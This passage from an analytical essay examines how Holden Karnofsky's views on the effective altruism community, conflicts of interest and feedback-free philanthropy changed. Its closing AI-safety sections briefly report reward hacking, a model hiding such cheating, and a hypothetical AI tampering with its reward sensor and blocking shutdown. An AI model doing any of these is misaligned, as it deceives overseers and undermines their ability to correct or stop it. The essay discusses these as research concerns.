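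He also found he had misjudged how the community's leading members argued. Key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute rarely relied on Pascal's mugging. They expected to give positive reasons to think their main scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%. Shulman impressed him most, because he knew a great deal about many subjects and read the literature as critically as GiveWell tried to.

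The community's organisations had lasted longer and seemed better run than Karnofsky had expected, and they had brought donors and strong job candidates to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. He called this a moderate update because it was too early to judge most of their long-run impact. The community had also become more recognisably altruistic. Less Wrong held a contest for the best article on efficient charity in 2010, and in 2012 Giving What We Can, which promotes giving, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, became full-time organisations. By 2016 Karnofsky thought the community was the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group", people who shared its basic goal and so could be especially useful as collaborators and critics.

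Over the same period he gave up the idea that he should become more like people with conventional achievements. If that idea had been right, learning more about these topics should have moved him towards conventional wisdom, but he moved towards the community's views instead. He decided that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about such questions, or had developed habits of thought suited to other work.

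Karnofsky was right to take a failed prediction seriously. But he himself judged whether it had failed, and he was seeing much more of the community in these years, after moving to San Francisco and visiting Britain twice. "Too busy to think about it" could also explain almost any successful person's disagreement, so each case needs checking to find out whether the person has thought about it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

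Karnofsky acknowledged that his changes of mind had helped cause each other. Taking AI risk more seriously improved his opinion of the community, which made him more inclined to think that its arguments, including those about AI, were carefully reasoned. This kind of mutual reinforcement can be sound or circular.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose Karnofsky starts 50% confident that the community is a reliable guide to causes. If it is reliable, a cause it champions has a 60% chance of being important, and otherwise 20%. He therefore starts with a 40% chance that AI risk is important. Then *Superintelligence* is well received, which is three times as likely if AI risk is important as if it isn't.

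| Evidence used | Community is reliable | AI risk is important |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| The book's reception | 61% | 67% |
| The book's reception, and a separate finding that biosecurity is important | 83% | 75% |
| The book's reception, used a second time | 71% | 71% |

In the third row, biosecurity raises the estimate for AI. The two causes are unrelated, but they can legitimately support each other because the same people championed both, and biosecurity is new evidence about those people. In the last row, he starts from the 61% in the second row and counts the book's reception again. Both numbers rise, although he has learned nothing new. If he kept doing this, he would end up certain that the community was reliable and 82% confident about AI.

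In Karnofsky's case for the community, farm animal welfare, biosecurity, and Shulman's knowledge of other subjects are separate pieces of evidence. But AI risk appears three times, as an early insight, as one of the causes on which he and the community converged, and as an accomplishment, because the community had drawn attention to it. The convergence adds very little to the early insight, but the accomplishment adds something because noticing a problem and persuading others to care about it are different skills.

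The convergence on causes was also less independent than it looks. Many employees of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy identified as part of the community, so some of the people assessing its favourite causes were its own members. Karnofsky later told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that Open Philanthropy had chosen its causes partly through research and partly based on whom it could hire. Open Philanthropy did not simply copy the community's list, since one of its largest programmes, on criminal justice reform in the United States, was not among the causes he credited to the community. But the agreement is still weaker evidence than it would have been from a foundation with no such ties.

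There is still a reasonable case for consulting the community about unusual causes, which is mainly what Karnofsky proposed. The case that the community's conclusions are usually right is weaker.

### Friends, advisers and grantees

Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether his views had changed because his social circle had. He said this was a real but relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy and had much closer ties to the community. His other housemates tended to sympathise with its goals but weren't closely involved, and he met most other members only through work.

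Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from 2013, partly supports Karnofsky, because it shows that his friends Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt were not just passing on MIRI's opinions. In it, he says the three of them often complained to each other about MIRI's bad strategy. Amodei doubted that an AI built with hard-to-understand perceptual systems would necessarily be dangerous, and Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up.

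The question became harder to dismiss in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and the case for the grant depended mainly on the influence Open Philanthropy would gain through the partnership. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions in judging OpenAI to be one of the two most suitable organisations for such a partnership.

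This shows that Karnofsky's 2016 answer was too narrow, though not that the grant was a mistake. He had considered how closely his friends were tied to effective altruism, but friends outside the community could still shape his view of AI, which was his main reason for thinking better of the community.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman described the grant as buying Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. He argued that OpenAI was probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence, and that it drew attention and money away from groups that were, such as MIRI. Hoffman was criticizing the grant's purpose more than the personal ties, but outsiders needed to know about both to judge the grant.

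According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to disclose relationships internally. In a later summary of its conflict-of-interest rules, Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its investigators are often closely tied to the people they fund. Depending on the conflict, an investigator may have to tell the other approvers, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw. These rules can catch favouritism towards a friend, but they are much less useful against an assumption that the investigator, the reviewer and the grantee all share.

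Funding a peer group also makes it harder to get criticism from that group. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris the joke that people who become philanthropists never tell another bad joke, because everyone laughs. He valued criticism but thought many people never believed that he did. Wiblin, who worked for 80,000 Hours, told listeners that its largest funder was Good Ventures, the foundation Karnofsky advised. The community was probably a better independent critic before Open Philanthropy began funding its growth.

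### Grants, FTX and Anthropic

Karnofsky put Beckstead in charge of grants to help the community grow. He had worried about how much staff time this would take, but now thought that one of the best things a philanthropist could do was give open-ended support to people who deeply shared the philanthropist's values. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI under its AI programme, with Beckstead as the investigator, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

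Karnofsky kept reservations about many of the community's ideas and some of its people and organisations, and by 2022 these extended to its central idea. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022), he wrote that he used to find "do the most good possible" too solid to argue about. He now thought it dangerous without moderation, because maximising one thing means setting everything else aside, and nobody can define or measure "good" well enough to justify that. He thought that if 20% of the community's utilitarians decided their theory permitted lying and breaking promises, the whole community would be noticeably dishonest, even if the other 80% disagreed. He believed that most members avoided such problems through ordinary good judgement, but that this could be fragile as the community grew. A commenter, Ardenlk, replied that members face stronger pressures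 towards moderation, since they want to be liked and to live normal lives.

Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known effective altruists. In *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot*, Karnofsky (2022) said he did not want to rush his reflections. He shared them in early 2023, and a Forum user, Lizka, collected them in *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*. Before the collapse he had some concerns about Bankman-Fried but did not see them as his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with Bankman-Fried or FTX. He regretted not doing more to help the community identify bad actors. He also came to value community building less, because one of its biggest apparent successes now looked like "a harm story". He still considered himself an effective altruist, but thought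 the name was poorly suited to reaching the wider public and preferred to build networks around particular causes.

Karnofsky also admitted that before FTX collapsed, he had been coming to think that Open Philanthropy should be less cautious and quicker to trust people who seemed to share its values. He attributed this partly to the apparent success of people associated with FTX, and probably in part to "a less rational response to peer pressure". This concerns a later period, but it casts some doubt on his confidence in 2016 that his friends' social influence on him was minor. FTX's collapse also weakens one of the reasons he gave in 2016, the community's success in attracting attention and donors. It has little bearing on whether the community was right about biosecurity or farm animals.

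Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that July he told Wiblin that some ways of reducing AI risk are open only to a company competing at the frontier, and that Anthropic was managing to compete while putting safety first. Critics worry that Anthropic speeds up the AI race. Before defending the company, he said that he was married to its president and co-founder and was "not exactly a neutral party here". He also said that much of what a nonprofit can offer is neutrality, and that people would not see him as neutral wherever he worked, "and rightly so". In 2016 he had asked readers to accept his own estimate of how much his friends had influenced him, but now he was telling listeners to discount his view of Anthropic, however impartial he thought he was.

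## Third change: ideas and projects without feedback loops

In 2007 Karnofsky thought that one person's reasoning, however careful, was very unlikely to reach correct conclusions by itself. He thought that people found good ideas through feedback loops, and that anyone who had been through many of them would also pick up subtle intuitions about how to get things done in general. He also thought that society relied on a selective process, in which many people try different things and whatever visibly succeeds, for example by making a profit, grows and attracts imitators.

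Karnofsky accepted that a few people, organisations and ideas, which he called "hits", have enormously more impact than the rest. But he saw little point in estimating in advance how many lives an ambitious project might save, because the estimate would be too uncertain. He preferred to judge a project by the people involved and by how many chances it would have to stumble on something its founders had not foreseen. He also wanted the founders to hear from as many people as possible, since no one person was likely to understand the whole situation.

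By this standard most charities looked bad. A charity gets money when donors like its appeals, whether or not its programme works, so it can improve its fundraising for years without learning anything about the people it exists to help. Karnofsky hoped GiveWell would correct this by measuring results, treating charities' claims sceptically and publishing its reasoning. This openness would bring GiveWell criticism from many directions and set an example for other nonprofits. He expected to revise GiveWell's plan many times, and to some degree he did. He suspected that ambitious foundations were ineffective too, and the Singularity Institute seemed to him a particularly strong example of the problem because it resisted tests of its ability.

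### The evidence from history

In Open Philanthropy's long 2016 document, Karnofsky says this change of mind is the hardest for him to trace. For one of his first GiveWell Labs projects, he looked at 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and he also asked large foundations about their successes and disappointments. He found more successes than he had expected, and they were more impressive. Many of the funders had achieved something close to their original plan with little of the feedback he had thought essential.

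He then read about the history of science and economic growth, mostly in his spare time, and found that some important breakthroughs had not come from competition or rapid trial and error. His examples were Bell Labs (the research arm of the American telephone monopoly), Xerox PARC (the copier company's laboratory in California) and DARPA (the US military's research agency). They faced little competition or accountability, and they made risky investments explicitly aimed at long-run impact. He also came to believe that deliberate government policy had played an important part in many countries' industrialisation.

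These cases are better evidence that projects can succeed without selection than that they can succeed without feedback. Bell Labs had few rivals, but its engineers could test a device, change it and test it again. Governments trying to industrialise could copy countries that had already done so, and copying what works is part of the selective process Karnofsky described. A donor could accept everything he says about these institutions and still refuse to back a project if no one can tell whether it is working.

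The thinkers he cited come closer to working without feedback. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used fairly simple logic to reach moral conclusions that many people found repugnant. Karnofsky would have expected many of them to look badly wrong in retrospect, but he found that Bentham had called for the abolition of slavery and the death penalty, equal rights for women, the right to divorce and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. He saw a similar pattern in other Enlightenment thinkers. As scientific examples, he mentioned Immanuel Kant's work on astronomy and Svante Arrhenius's work on the greenhouse effect. He also thought that past futurists' long-term predictions had been right often enough to show that forecasting was not futile.

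Bentham is impressive mostly for his moral views. Readers today judge those views by values he helped to spread, and being right about divorce doesn't show that someone can predict what a programme will achieve. One of his most ambitious practical projects was the panopticon, a prison in which a hidden inspector could watch any cell. He never got it built, and many people now find the idea sinister.

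### Survivorship bias

A donor can learn little from a list of successes without the failures. Karnofsky knew this, but he had gathered his cases informally and kept no good records. He found *Asimov's Chronology of Science & Discovery* the most useful book on the history of science, but a chronology of discoveries leaves out most of the failed ideas that people had been confident in.

For foundations, he replied that many of the philanthropic hits came from the very few largest and best-known ones, so he doubted that these were just the lucky few among an enormous number of funders. That is reasonable, but a large foundation makes many grants, and the successes he read about may be the lucky few among those. This wouldn't matter to a donor if the hits were worth more than everything the foundations spent, but nobody can work that out from 100 successes without knowing what the other grants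 cost.

His reply about scientists is stronger. Many scientists made several important contributions, sometimes in unrelated fields. Suppose that 1,000 thinkers each have a 1% chance of being right about a bold idea by luck. About ten will be right about their first idea, but there is only about a one-in-ten chance that any of them will also be right about their second, so repeated success suggests skill. Karnofsky also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own fields, as Linus Pauling was about vitamin C, and found fewer than he expected. Some people probably can reason their way to the truth from sparse facts, but a donor still has to identify them before anyone knows whether they are right.

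His work at GiveWell also raised his opinion of charities, because on site visits he saw fewer problems than he had expected, even at charities that did not meet GiveWell's criteria. By his 2007 reasoning, his opinion should have fallen, since measuring charities' results turned out to be much harder than he had expected. He began to accept softer signs of progress, such as hiring people with good reputations or getting media attention. But a charity can do both while helping nobody, which was his original complaint about the feedback charities get.

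### Simple arguments with surprising conclusions

Karnofsky still credited feedback and selection with an overwhelming share of human progress, but he no longer thought they were necessary for it. He used to expect simple, logical arguments with no clear flaw to collapse on investigation if they led to a surprising conclusion and made many people uncomfortable. After changing his mind, he would take such arguments seriously until someone found a flaw, because they often turn out to be real advances. His examples were Bentham's views, the case for AI risk, and Open Philanthropy's work on immigration policy and land use reform.

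Apart from Bentham's, these arguments had so far survived only Open Philanthropy's own investigation, and in 2016 it was too early to know whether the grants would do much good. The rule is still sensible because it is about what to pay attention to, and dismissing a good argument can do far more harm than spending some time on a bad one. Karnofsky still wanted a thorough investigation before any bet. He thought people with little time for that could reasonably keep to something like his old view and give to GiveWell's top charities, and he rejected the claim that this is irrational for anyone who cares about future generations. He also thought that much of the effective altruism community, including the members who impressed him most, still gave feedback loops too little weight.

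Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously. This makes feedback scarce even when every result is easy to see. Suppose one grant in 20 succeeds and is worth 100 times its cost, so the average grant returns five times what it cost. A funder who makes 20 such grants has a 36% chance of seeing no success at all. A worthless strategy is less than three times as likely as this one to produce 20 failures in a row. A hits-based funder has to rely on argument much more than GiveWell does, so it matters how well people can reason about the distant future.

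### The record of long-range forecasts

Karnofsky hoped to publish more about past futurists, and the first piece appeared the same month. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, looked at a famous book of predictions by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser, who had defended the Singularity Institute in 2012, now worked for Open Philanthropy. A 2002 assessment had judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90–95% confident in their forecasts, and concluded that they were grossly overconfident.

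Three years later, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from past forecasts. He commissioned a new study from the researchers behind an earlier one, but its results were also hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. But forecasters rarely gave their degree of confidence, and usually nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending past trends, would have predicted. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters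 had no feedback loop either.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments avoid most of these problems, because he could compare experts' forecasts with random guesses. But when he published his results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and his "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that time, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

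In 2022 Karnofsky tried something simpler. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, because they thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb Research, a small consultancy, collected 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction and marked the predictions it found. The table gives the results that Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column is a stricter calculation from the same numbers.

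| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Share right, counting ambiguous cases as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Asimov looked quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

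A score of 44% would be excellent if a well-informed person at the time had given each prediction a 10% chance, but poor if that person had given each a 50% chance. Arb's scorers rated the difficulty of each prediction, but decades later, when they knew what had happened. Most predictions also had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in that writer's average.

The results also depend heavily on how strict the scorers are. Karnofsky cites two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many were judged true as false after ten years, but false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one after twenty. When scorers count near misses as wrong, Kurzweil and the futurists Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon each score 10% or less.

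Karnofsky argued that forecasts about transformative AI deserve more trust than any of these, because the people making them had spent thousands of hours on the evidence and stated their uncertainty as probabilities. The extra work probably helps, but nobody knows how much. By 2023 he was more cautious about the record. "We don't know what the track record of futurists is", he said in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), adding that he had not yet worked through the criticisms of his article. The record is enough to reject the view that thinking about the distant future is always useless, but it gives a funder little reason to rely on any particular forecast.

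### AI safety as a test case

AI safety is an example of this change in practice. Karnofsky wrote in a May 2016 post on the philanthropic opportunity in AI that he had long considered the cause important and neglected. His biggest reservation was tractability, meaning whether anyone could do something useful about it. He had put significant weight on the argument that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that AI would by then work so differently that today's technical research would be irrelevant.

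Karnofsky gave two reasons for changing his view. One was that he had come to see at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20years, and the argument about irrelevance is much weaker if AI comes that soon. He held the 10% figure with only "moderate robustness" and was highly confident only of 1%. At 10%, research that helps only if AI comes early has a tenth of the expected value it would have if early AI were certain, but he thought the stakes more than made up for this. AI has advanced so fast since then that his estimate now looks cautious.

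The other reason was that he had learned of technical problems worth working on regardless of when transformative AI arrived. His example began with a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A more capable program acting in the real world might discover, perhaps only after passing its tests, that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from shutting it down. Karnofsky thought researchers could already look for designs that avoid this problem.

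Even if that research led nowhere, he thought Open Philanthropy could get more people with the right skills thinking about the risks. Foundations can support a field steadily for many years without expecting immediate results, often because they trust a group's leaders and mission. Open Philanthropy already took this approach to immigration policy. The argument is reasonable but hard to prove wrong, because the field can grow even if all its research fails, and a larger field is worth having only if its members eventually do something useful.

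Karnofsky did look for some feedback. He planned a formal review after about a year, and his team requested 35 conversations with AI researchers, trying especially hard to reach sceptics. By May they had held 25 and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. These conversations could test the plan but not its results, and he acknowledged the work might be futile.

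In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that around 2016 researchers mostly theorised, because no AI system was capable enough for interesting experiments. He said others tried to raise awareness or build a community without knowing whether it was working, and Open Philanthropy "had no idea how our work was going". He also recalled being rather negative about alignment research and not expecting much from it, even though Open Philanthropy would fund it. This is a less hopeful view of the research than he gave readers in May 2016, though a hits-based funder can back work that will probably fail.

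He now thinks the situation has reversed. Researchers can train a model to misbehave, try a remedy and see whether the model misbehaves less often. One target is reward hacking, in which a model only appears to complete a task, for example by writing the expected answers into a program that doesn't work. He said it apparently helps somewhat to tell the model during training that such tricks are fine, and in real use that they are not. Training then rewards the model for following its instructions rather than breaking them.

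So a problem related to the one he described in 2016 did appear as AI systems became more capable, which counts in favour of thinking ahead. It doesn't show that the early research helped to solve the problem. Researchers got their feedback because AI companies built better models, and a sceptic who had waited until 2025 would have had it too. The best defence of the early research is that without it, fewer trained people and organisations would have been ready to use that feedback. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the difference was, and AI companies had their own reasons to hire people who could stop models from cheating.

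The new feedback is also imperfect. Karnofsky warned that training against reward hacking may only teach a model to hide it, though he thinks researchers can put some bounds on this while models remain fairly unreliable. A model that cheats less on coding tasks may also still be dangerous, and nobody can safely test the work against the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

Open Philanthropy's experience in another field supports his older view. In the same interview, Karnofsky said farm animal welfare was probably its most successful programme in general impact. Many advocates had been handing out leaflets to persuade people not to eat meat, but the advocates Open Philanthropy funded asked companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed quickly, others followed, and the advocates could go back to those that broke their promises. He estimated that companies had kept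 about half the promises, maybe more. The advocates could see what worked and repeat it, much as he had recommended in 2007.

In the 2023 interview he said that it is usually right to adapt to problems as they appear. He made an exception for AI because it might speed up science and technology so much that people would have no time to adjust. This argument for acting without feedback is narrower than his 2016 argument, and it depends much more on how fast AI will change the world than on how well Bentham or Asimov foresaw the future.
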